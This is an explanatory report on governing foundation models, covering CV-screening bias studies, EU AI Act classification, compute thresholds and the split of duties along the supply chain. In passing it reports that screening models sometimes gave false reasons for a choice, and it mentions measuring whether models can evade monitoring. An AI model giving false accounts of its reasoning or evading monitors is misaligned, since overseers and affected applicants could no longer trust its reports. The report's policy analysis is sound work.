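# Governing generative AI: which existing practices transfer to foundation models and which need redesign

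## What were AI governance practices built for, and what is different about foundation models?

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards and in-house procedures that organisations use to keep artificial intelligence lawful, accurate and safe. Much of it dates from the decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The systems that worried regulators then mostly did one job each, such as scoring loan applicants, screening tenants or estimating whether a defendant would reoffend. Companies and public bodies have since adopted generative models, which produce text, images, audio, video or code and can each do many jobs. Governments and firms have therefore had to ask whether their existing procedures still work.

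### Predictive systems and foundation models

A predictive system outputs a score, a class or a forecast for one defined task. Its developers usually build it by supervised learning. They collect past cases, label each one with the outcome they want to predict (the "ground truth"), and adjust the model until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. They hold back some cases, called the holdout set, to test the model on cases it was not trained on. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that this test follows naturally from the training because the evaluator reuses the same data pipeline and measures the same task.

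A foundation model doesn't start from such a task. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The nearest term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, the developer hides words in an enormous body of text and adjusts the model until it predicts them well. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden words are the correct answers.

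Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. Developers of commercial models do a good deal of fine-tuning themselves, in a stage they call post-training, so that the model follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. Prompting leaves the model unchanged. The user describes a task in ordinary language and the model attempts it. Bommasani and colleagues trace this ability to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had neither trained GPT-3 specifically to do this nor anticipated that it could.

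A model also differs from the product built on it. Under the EU's AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. OpenAI, for example, built the ChatGPT system around the GPT-3.5 model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found that definitions of "model" were sparse and often relied on the definition of "system". It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This distinction affected who was held responsible in a Chinese case over the app AlienChat. The court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material and did not fault the maker of the underlying model, because the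 components around the model had led it to produce the material. AI agents, products that carry out tasks with some independence, also count as systems, since the European Commission explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface.

Whoever makes the foundation model is upstream. Whoever adapts it, builds with it or uses it is downstream.

### Two ways to rank a pile of CVs

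Suppose a firm has two thousand applications for one post and wants a ranked list of candidates. It could train a model on its hiring records, with past CVs as the inputs and whether each applicant was hired as the ground truth, and have the model score each new applicant. Or a recruiter could paste the job advertisement and the CVs into a general-purpose language model and ask it to rank the best twenty, with reasons.

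Amazon built a similar scoring model. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that a team at the company began in 2014 to build software that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings were not gender-neutral. The software marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised those terms but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone.

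It is harder to say how many employers use language models as the recruiter does. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suppose that many smaller companies and government agencies use unmodified language models for hiring, and cite anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters do so without their employer's approval. They acknowledge that reliable statistics are unavailable because of business secrecy.

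### The inherited practices and their assumptions

AI governance inherited six main practices from the era of predictive systems. An impact assessment, done before an organisation adopts a system, sets out whom the system could harm and what the organisation will do about it. In model validation, which banks formalised, reviewers check that a model predicts well enough for its purpose. A bias audit compares a system's selection rates or error rates across groups of people. Documentation, such as a model card, records what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Approval before sale, which comes from product safety, requires the maker to show that a product meets legal requirements before it reaches the market. Monitoring after sale looks for faults that appear only in use. Several of these practices already apply to hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs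 Hire Fairly?*, note that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and that the EU classes recruitment systems as high-risk, which means they need conformity assessment and continued monitoring.

Behind all six lie some or all of five assumptions:

1. The developer knows the system's purpose in advance.
2. Evaluators can check its outputs against a correct answer.
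3. One organisation controls the data, the model and the use.
4. The system stays fixed between reviews.
5. The organisation can list the people affected.

The firm's scoring model meets these assumptions fairly well. It only ranks applicants to one employer, the employer owns the records and the model, and the ranking method changes only when somebody retrains it. The second assumption was always the weakest, because a record of past hires shows whom managers chose, and they may have chosen badly, but it did provide a definite outcome to check against.

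### How a general-purpose model strains them

The language model's developer did not build it to rank CVs and may never learn that anyone uses it that way. Wang and colleagues list children's stories, legal drafting and programming among the uses of general-purpose models, each with its own risks, and argue that any rule meant to cover them all has to leave out the details that make each one worrying. The recruiter does know the purpose, so the firm could write an impact assessment for CV ranking if it knew that the ranking was going on, but it may not know. A scoring model needed a dataset, a budget and a team, and somebody had to approve them. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study centred on policing, observe that creating a new application now takes no more than writing a prompt. Schneider, Kuss and colleagues (2024), in *Governance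 of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, describe employees who take up such tools on their own initiative, which blurs the line between developer and user.

The firm also lacks correct answers at first, because the language model comes with no holdout set of the firm's applicants. Castleman and colleagues partly solved this by creating pairs of CVs in which the evaluator knows which candidate is better. They took 186 job advertisements, had language models write a CV that met exactly the stated requirements, and then produced a weaker version by deleting one to three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding preferred ones. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which language model had written the CVs. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so in 44% or 50%, mostly because it abstained.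 With a difference of three, several models reached 98% or 99%. When the candidates were equally qualified, models sometimes still picked one and gave a false reason, such as better formatting.

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones did better, so the scores are probably out of date. The method is still valid, though Castleman and colleagues describe a good result as necessary but not sufficient. Their pairs don't test whether a model chooses sensibly between an applicant with more experience and one with better training, which is the sort of choice recruiters face. On real CVs, accuracy fell by nine percentage points on average. The recruiter also asked for reasons as well as a ranking. Relins and Birks point out that a written analysis can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true, and that there is no agreed standard for marking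 one.

The two tools differ most in who controls them. Amazon's engineers could edit the terms that their software penalised. A firm that reaches a proprietary language model over the internet cannot inspect its parameters, and the developer does not know what the firm wants in an employee. There may also be other companies between them, such as one that fine-tuned the model and another that built recruitment software around it. Wang and colleagues note that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how the original developer built it, and that afterwards nobody can cleanly separate each party's contribution to a bad result. Some employers also bought hiring software from outside vendors in the predictive era. By 2018 the start-up HireVue had Unilever and Hilton as customers for its automated analysis of video interviews, according to Dastin. But HireVue and its customers both knew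 what the product was for.

A language model's ranking can also change when the developer replaces the model, the firm switches supplier or a recruiter rewords the prompt. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models about 24,000 pairs of candidates each, identical except for names that signalled race, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

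The panel contains only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a general shift between generations. But it does show that an auditor cannot assume that a result for one model holds for its successor, since even the direction of the bias may reverse. A firm could fix the model version and the prompt, and repeat the audit whenever either changes.

The last assumption fails in a way that no single employer would notice. A scoring model affects the people who apply to one firm, whereas a general-purpose model may screen applicants for many firms at once. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models from ten providers, each before and after post-training, on invented applicants in 76 occupations. After post-training, the models agreed with one another much more, and the rate of "systemic exclusion", the paper's term for an applicant being rejected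 everywhere, rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age, chiefly because post-training had made the models less favourable to older applicants.

Some of that agreement is welcome, because post-training also made the models better at matching skills to jobs. The models were small enough to run on a single processor, so the size of the effect in leading commercial products is unknown. But they came from different companies, which suggests that employers would not avoid the problem by choosing different suppliers. Bommasani and colleagues had warned in 2021 that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. Bone and colleagues found the problem even though their ten models were not all built on the same foundation model.

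### Extend the old rules, or write new ones?

The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) advises governments to examine their existing regulations before drafting new ones to fill the gaps. This seems sensible where the harm is familiar. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her age wrongs her in the same way whichever tool produced the shortlist. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that rules should generally apply to uses and consequences, because a rule aimed at the model itself can only target technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, and regulators can learn little about hiring or lending from these. Within companies, Schneider and colleagues extend an earlier governance framework. They keep its subjects (data, model, system and organisation) and add people, because employees' prompts now help determine what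 the tool does.

Relins and Birks think this extension misses what made the old practices work. To build a narrow tool, a team had to specify the task, inspect the data and measure the errors, and that work made it possible to answer questions about safety. People can prompt a general-purpose model without doing any of it, so checking becomes optional for a tool that is already running. Relins and Birks also reject human review as a substitute, because a reviewer can find the error in a fluent analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or redoing it. They want governance documents to state which provisions apply to narrow tools and which to general-purpose models, and they would pause the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until suitable evaluation methods exist. They would classify any product built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrowly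 it is packaged.

This objection is more convincing for a police intelligence summary than for a ranked list. Relins and Birks argue that there is no established method for gathering evidence before deployment, but Castleman and colleagues built a usable, if idealised, test for CV ranking without access to the models' training data. The remaining problem is practical, because somebody has to run the test and a recruiter working alone in a browser window is unlikely to do so.

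Another argument for separate rules is that the model that ranks CVs might also help somebody develop a biological weapon, a risk that no employer's impact assessment will cover. Wang and colleagues have doubts about rules aimed at models, but accept them where rules about use are impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits of such a rule outweigh its harms. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed that more capable models should face broader and more rigorous evaluation before release and closer monitoring after it. Employers downstream get the model too late to do the pre-release evaluation.

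### When a practice transfers

Each view fits some harms and not others, so it makes more sense to judge each practice separately. A practice transfers to foundation models if its assumptions still hold, or if they can be restored by having a different actor carry it out or by doing it at a different time. Otherwise, it needs redesign.

The language model's developer cannot properly audit the firm's CV ranking for bias, because the developer knows neither the job nor the applicants. The employer knows both, so responsibility for the audit shifts to the employer, who must repeat it whenever the model or prompt changes rather than on a fixed date. This works only if the employer has the necessary access and skill, which is doubtful for a small firm with no technical staff. Even a competent audit by one employer would miss the exclusion that Bone and colleagues measured, because that harm lies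 in the overlap between many employers' decisions. An auditor would need results from many employers at once to detect it.

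## How can rules classify a model that has no fixed purpose?

Laws sort AI products into groups and attach heavier duties to the riskier ones, such as requiring an employer to audit a CV-ranking tool or a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers could sort predictive systems by purpose. A foundation model has no fixed purpose, so lawmakers have also considered how the seller describes the product, how much computation was used to train it and how large the company behind it is.

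### Sorting by use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the levels as unacceptable, high and limited. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems if they meet a long list of requirements, while for limited-risk systems they mainly have to disclose the use of AI. The level depends on the use, so the same face-matching software can fall into one level when it unlocks a phone and another when police use it to pick people out of a crowd.

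Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas including employment, education, credit, law enforcement and migration. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance almost certainly counts as profiling.

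The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. Providers of hiring tools carry out this assessment themselves.

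All of this depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) of the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The evidence for that purpose is what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The idea comes from product safety law, where a manufacturer states what a device is for and regulators judge the device against that statement. It suits the scoring model from the CV example, but the provider of a general-purpose assistant makes no comparable statement.

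### The AI Act's two tracks

The Council and the European Parliament, which had to agree on the final law, responded to ChatGPT's release by adding a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Act therefore covers these models whatever people use them for, in addition to classifying systems by their use.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk arising from the most advanced models. Their providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

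Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, because only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the provider complies. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

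One product can fall under both the rules for general-purpose models and the rules based on use. OpenAI has duties under the first set for the GPT model inside ChatGPT, while the second set applies to ChatGPT as a system. How well the model is documented doesn't determine whether the system is high-risk.

The tracks also run to different timetables. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the European Parliament's timeline give these dates:

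| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Missing standards caused much of the delay. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Meanwhile, the newer track became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market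 access*). The EU can therefore already penalise the developer of the model that ranks the CVs, although the high-risk requirements for CV ranking are still a year away.

### When broad marketing makes a product high-risk

The model track leaves open how the use-based track should treat a general-purpose assistant. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers systems that their providers present as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions. If the provider doesn't consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will be deemed to include them, and the system will count as high-risk. This applies in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

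The Commission would look at the whole set of materials, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies and advertising. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them.

Suppose a vendor advertises its assistant for any office task and shows a sample prompt for shortlisting job applicants, while its terms of service forbid use in hiring. Under paragraph 12, the prohibition fails because the advertising encourages the use it forbids. The assistant is high-risk, and from 2 December 2027 the vendor must meet the requirements for a hiring system. The vendor may also have to meet the high-risk requirements for other uses it did not exclude, such as marking exams or assessing loan applicants.

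Suppose the vendor rules out recruitment in every document and advertisement. The assistant's possible use in hiring then does not make it high-risk, but the recruiter's employer may take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, those duties can fall on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is unclear whether an employee who pastes CVs into a browser window has changed the purpose in this sense, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The case is much clearer for a company that builds recruitment software on the same model, because it sells the product for a listed high-risk use.

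The main argument for paragraph 12 is that providers could otherwise escape regulation by being vague about a product's purpose. A company selling a CV-ranking tool would need a conformity assessment, while a competitor whose product ranked CVs and did many other tasks would not.

But the paragraph is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. The draft explains in paragraph 10 that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, yet two paragraphs later it treats foreseeability as one reason to place a use within that purpose. The Commission could reply that a use is not misuse if the provider never excluded it. That reply works for a provider that says nothing about hiring, but it is weaker for one that forbids hiring uses in its terms and only hints at them in its advertising.

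The test that Castleman and colleagues built covers only CV ranking. A vendor deemed to offer every use in Annex III would also need comparable evidence for grading, lending, border control and many other uses. Few vendors would attempt this. Most would probably exclude the listed uses in all their materials, which is easy but would not stop a recruiter who never reads them. The draft calls for clear, concrete and coherent descriptions of the limits, but paragraph 12 does not call for vendors to enforce them, for example by making the assistant decline to rank applicants. As drafted, the paragraph would do more to make marketing consistent than to control how people use the product.

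The European Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. It does not seem to have adopted a final text by early December 2026, though anyone relying on the wording should check. Even a final text would not bind the courts, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Counting operations

The model track needed some way to pick out the most dangerous models without referring to their use. EU lawmakers chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the developer used to train the model. For most language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

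C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for these N counts only the active ones.

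Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 floating-point operations. Training the same model on another 1.7 trillion tokens, about 11% more data, would take it over. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models accept a 30% margin of error in such estimates, so a developer who reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used more than 10^25.

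Three thresholds matter most. The last column gives the model size, calculated with the formula, at which training on 16.7 trillion tokens would reach each threshold.

| Threshold | Source | Effect | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Commission's 2025 guidelines | Indicates a general-purpose model, if it can generate language, or images or video from text | 1 billion |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of systemic risk | 100 billion |
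| 10^26 FLOP | California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | Makes a foundation model a "frontier model" | 1 trillion |

These compute thresholds serve different purposes. The lowest is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech stays outside the category however much compute went into it. At 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. California's threshold is part of a definition, so a developer has no similar way to argue that a model above it is harmless.

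The laws also count compute used after the first training run. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. The EU also counts cumulative training compute, but it applies a separate one-third rule to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider.

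### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Training compute is an attractive measure for regulators because developers can easily estimate it before training starts, and because more compute has generally produced more capable models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended it for these reasons as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not for deciding what safeguards a model needs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, was more sceptical because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

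Early critics often objected that compute thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. The number of new models above each threshold would grow every year, whereas a threshold that moved with the largest training run to date would cover a steadier number, about 14 to 16 models a year. Orrick similarly warned that California's fixed threshold could come to cover many more developers than the legislature intended.

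A fixed line can also miss models that matter, such as those made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". For example, a teacher with one trillion parameters might take 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the teacher would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write one trillion tokens of worked answers. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on those answers and 14 trillion other tokens would take another 1.8 × 10^24. The total is 3.8 × 10^24, well below the EU's line of 10^25, although the teacher's training compute was ten times that line. This total includes generating the answers, because the Act's recitals count synthetic data generation as training compute. It excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which a developer who only bought access to the teacher would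 not know.

New York's legislature tried to address this problem in a bill it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

Better training methods can have the same effect as distillation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. He credited rapid progress in algorithms and added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. If so, forecasts that rely on such estimates probably overstate how many models will cross the compute thresholds.

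The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. So Anthropic appears to have counted much the same things as California does. A model at the frontier of capability can therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

This does not exempt Anthropic from the law, because a single model above the threshold makes its maker a frontier developer. The disclosure covered only "most" models, and another commenter in the same thread thought that the company's largest, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But duties that apply to each new frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report, would not cover a Claude model below the threshold. The disclosure is less damaging to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since a model trained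 with less than 10^26 FLOP may still be several times over it.

Many proposals to control AI by treaty would have inspectors monitor large computing clusters, on the theory that nobody could train a dangerous model anywhere else. As backslashN pointed out, that theory weakens as the compute needed to train a frontier model falls towards what an unmonitored cluster could supply.

Post-training explains part of the gap between compute and capability. Kaplan compared three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Their losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3, which the company trained by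 reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. These comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different text and the models were tested under different settings.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's own index rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before. The change came in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the timing does not prove that these methods caused it.

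A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as technology improves. Cheaper chips let more developers cross it with unremarkable models, and better methods let the best developers stay below it. A regulator could therefore end up with a long list of models to supervise and still miss one that matters.

One response is to change the threshold, and both jurisdictions have planned for this. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would cover more of the efficient models, but also many ordinary ones.

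### What could replace the compute line?

California's law sets useful tests for any replacement for compute. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says that when the department reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can know before training or deployment that the law will cover them, whether coverage is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two tests but worse on the third, as the mistaken public estimates of Claude's compute show.

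#### Another technical measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than compute does, because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all, as the three Sonnet models show. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own alignment risks.

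#### Capability tests

Kaplan would rather combine several measurements, including what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI is done by AI. Testing what a model can do seems the natural basis for classification, since compute was a proxy for capability. For example, if a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, the amount of compute used to train it hardly matters.

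A developer gets capability test results only after spending the money on training, so it can't know in advance which duties will apply. The results also depend on which tests the evaluator picks and how hard it tries to draw out the model's abilities, which gives a developer that wants a low score some room to get one. The abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Capability tests are therefore better suited to deciding what safeguards a known model needs than to deciding which of thousands of models a law should cover.

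#### Designation by a regulator

A regulator could instead name the models that need supervision, as the EU's AI Act already allows. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, among other things. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

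The power to designate models could catch the distilled student model that the compute threshold misses. But it gives developers less certainty, and a designation takes time to prepare while new models appear every few weeks. The regulator would also need to know a good deal about models whose developers have not had to notify it. Designation makes sense as a supplement for the few cases a numerical rule gets wrong, but as the main method it would require too much of the regulator.

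#### Rules that attach to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier rules should apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than be triggered by the properties of a single model. Much of what a regulator wants to know concerns the whole company, such as how it secures its models, supervises the AI agents it uses internally and decides what to release. These practices do not depend on whether a particular training run falls below a threshold.

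California's frontier AI law bases a developer's duties on both compute and revenue. Developers that pass the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue have the fullest duties, while those that pass only the compute threshold have lighter ones, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws. A Michigan bill would use spending instead of compute, covering any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

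Anthropic looks very different when measured by its spending rather than by the size of its training runs. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarterly bill. Much of the rest pays for experiments and for running models for customers. A test based on total spending would therefore cover Anthropic by a huge margin, however efficient its training became.

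Company-level rules do well on California's criteria. A company knows its revenue and spending before it trains a model, and auditors already check both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public company-level measurements of how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute between activities.

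These thresholds can miss small firms, which could distil a capable model, or fine-tune an open-weight one for a dangerous purpose, without coming near $100 million. A revenue test can also miss a well-funded laboratory that trains powerful models for years before it sells anything, a problem Michigan's spending test avoids. On 18 November, the Governor of California (2026) announced recommendations, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. This would close both gaps, but even the smallest developer would then have to meet some requirements.

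Company size also doesn't indicate which of a large developer's models need intensive testing. Anthropic or Google may release a small model for summarising email in the same month as one that can find flaws in banking software. A sensible law would use the company test to decide who must maintain safety procedures and open them to inspection, and capability tests to decide which models need the strictest safeguards. Compute would still be useful as an early warning of a large new model. If California changed its definitions this way, its law would fully cover the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but a start-up with a powerful distilled model would still not be covered unless a regulator could designate it.

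## Which duties fall on the model's maker and which on those who build with it?

Once a law has classified a model or system, it must also assign each duty to someone. For predictive systems this was often easy, because one firm held the data, trained the model and used the scores. Suppose instead that a software company licenses a language model, adds a prompt and an interface, and sells the result to a retailer as a CV-ranking tool. The model's maker knows how it trained and tested the model, but not that a retailer is using it to choose warehouse staff. The retailer knows the job and the applicants but cannot inspect the model. The software company, or builder, knows a little about the model and a little about how the retailer uses it.

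### Who can act most cheaply?

A common principle is to give each duty to whoever has the information and ability to perform it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi applied this idea to accidents in 1970 and called that party the "cheapest cost avoider". For AI, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises each organisation to take on the tasks for which it has enough information and capability, or substantially more than others in the chain. This includes organisations that could develop the capability, so a company cannot escape a duty by choosing not to learn. Teichmann (2026) considers control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and concludes that those who design and train foundation models should have duties of transparency and safety.

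The principle gives different answers depending on how the CV tool fails.

**Biased training.** Suppose the tool ranks older applicants too low because of how the maker trained the model. Bone and colleagues found that post-training can have this effect. The maker can correct the model once for every customer, while each builder would need its own workaround, which might not succeed. But the maker may never notice the problem, because it doesn't see the job description or the applicants. The builder or the retailer can detect it by comparing selection rates across age groups. Both the maker and those downstream therefore need duties, and a way to tell each other what they find.

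Suppose the builder's prompt tells the model to prefer "recent graduates", which puts older applicants at a disadvantage. The builder can fix this quickly. The maker may never notice the prompt among millions of others, and it can't tell whether the job is a graduate traineeship, which might justify the preference. If the retailer's own staff wrote the prompt, the duty should move from the builder to the retailer.

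Suppose the retailer rejects everyone below twentieth place without anybody reading their CVs. Only the retailer can assign a reviewer and pay for their time. The builder can help by showing each CV beside its ranking and letting the reviewer change the order. But Relins and Birks's objection still applies, because a reviewer who wants to catch every mistake has to redo the ranking. Reading a random sample of the rejected CVs would take much less time and might still reveal a pattern.

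### What the EU requires of each party

#### The model's maker

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the maker to give builders enough documentation to understand the model and meet their own legal duties. The retailer has no right to this documentation and depends on what the builder passes on.

A maker that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the parameters along with information on the architecture and usage, does not have to provide this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. The maker still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data.

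The duties can also pass to a builder that did not train the model. If a maker clearly excludes the EU from its market and a builder sells a product containing the model there anyway, the Commission treats the builder as the model's provider, so the builder would have to document a training process it had no part in.

#### The system's provider

The builder of the CV tool is the provider of a high-risk system. It must manage risks, complete the conformity assessment, write instructions for the retailer, monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents. The builder can test the tool's rankings, but it cannot examine the maker's training data for bias.

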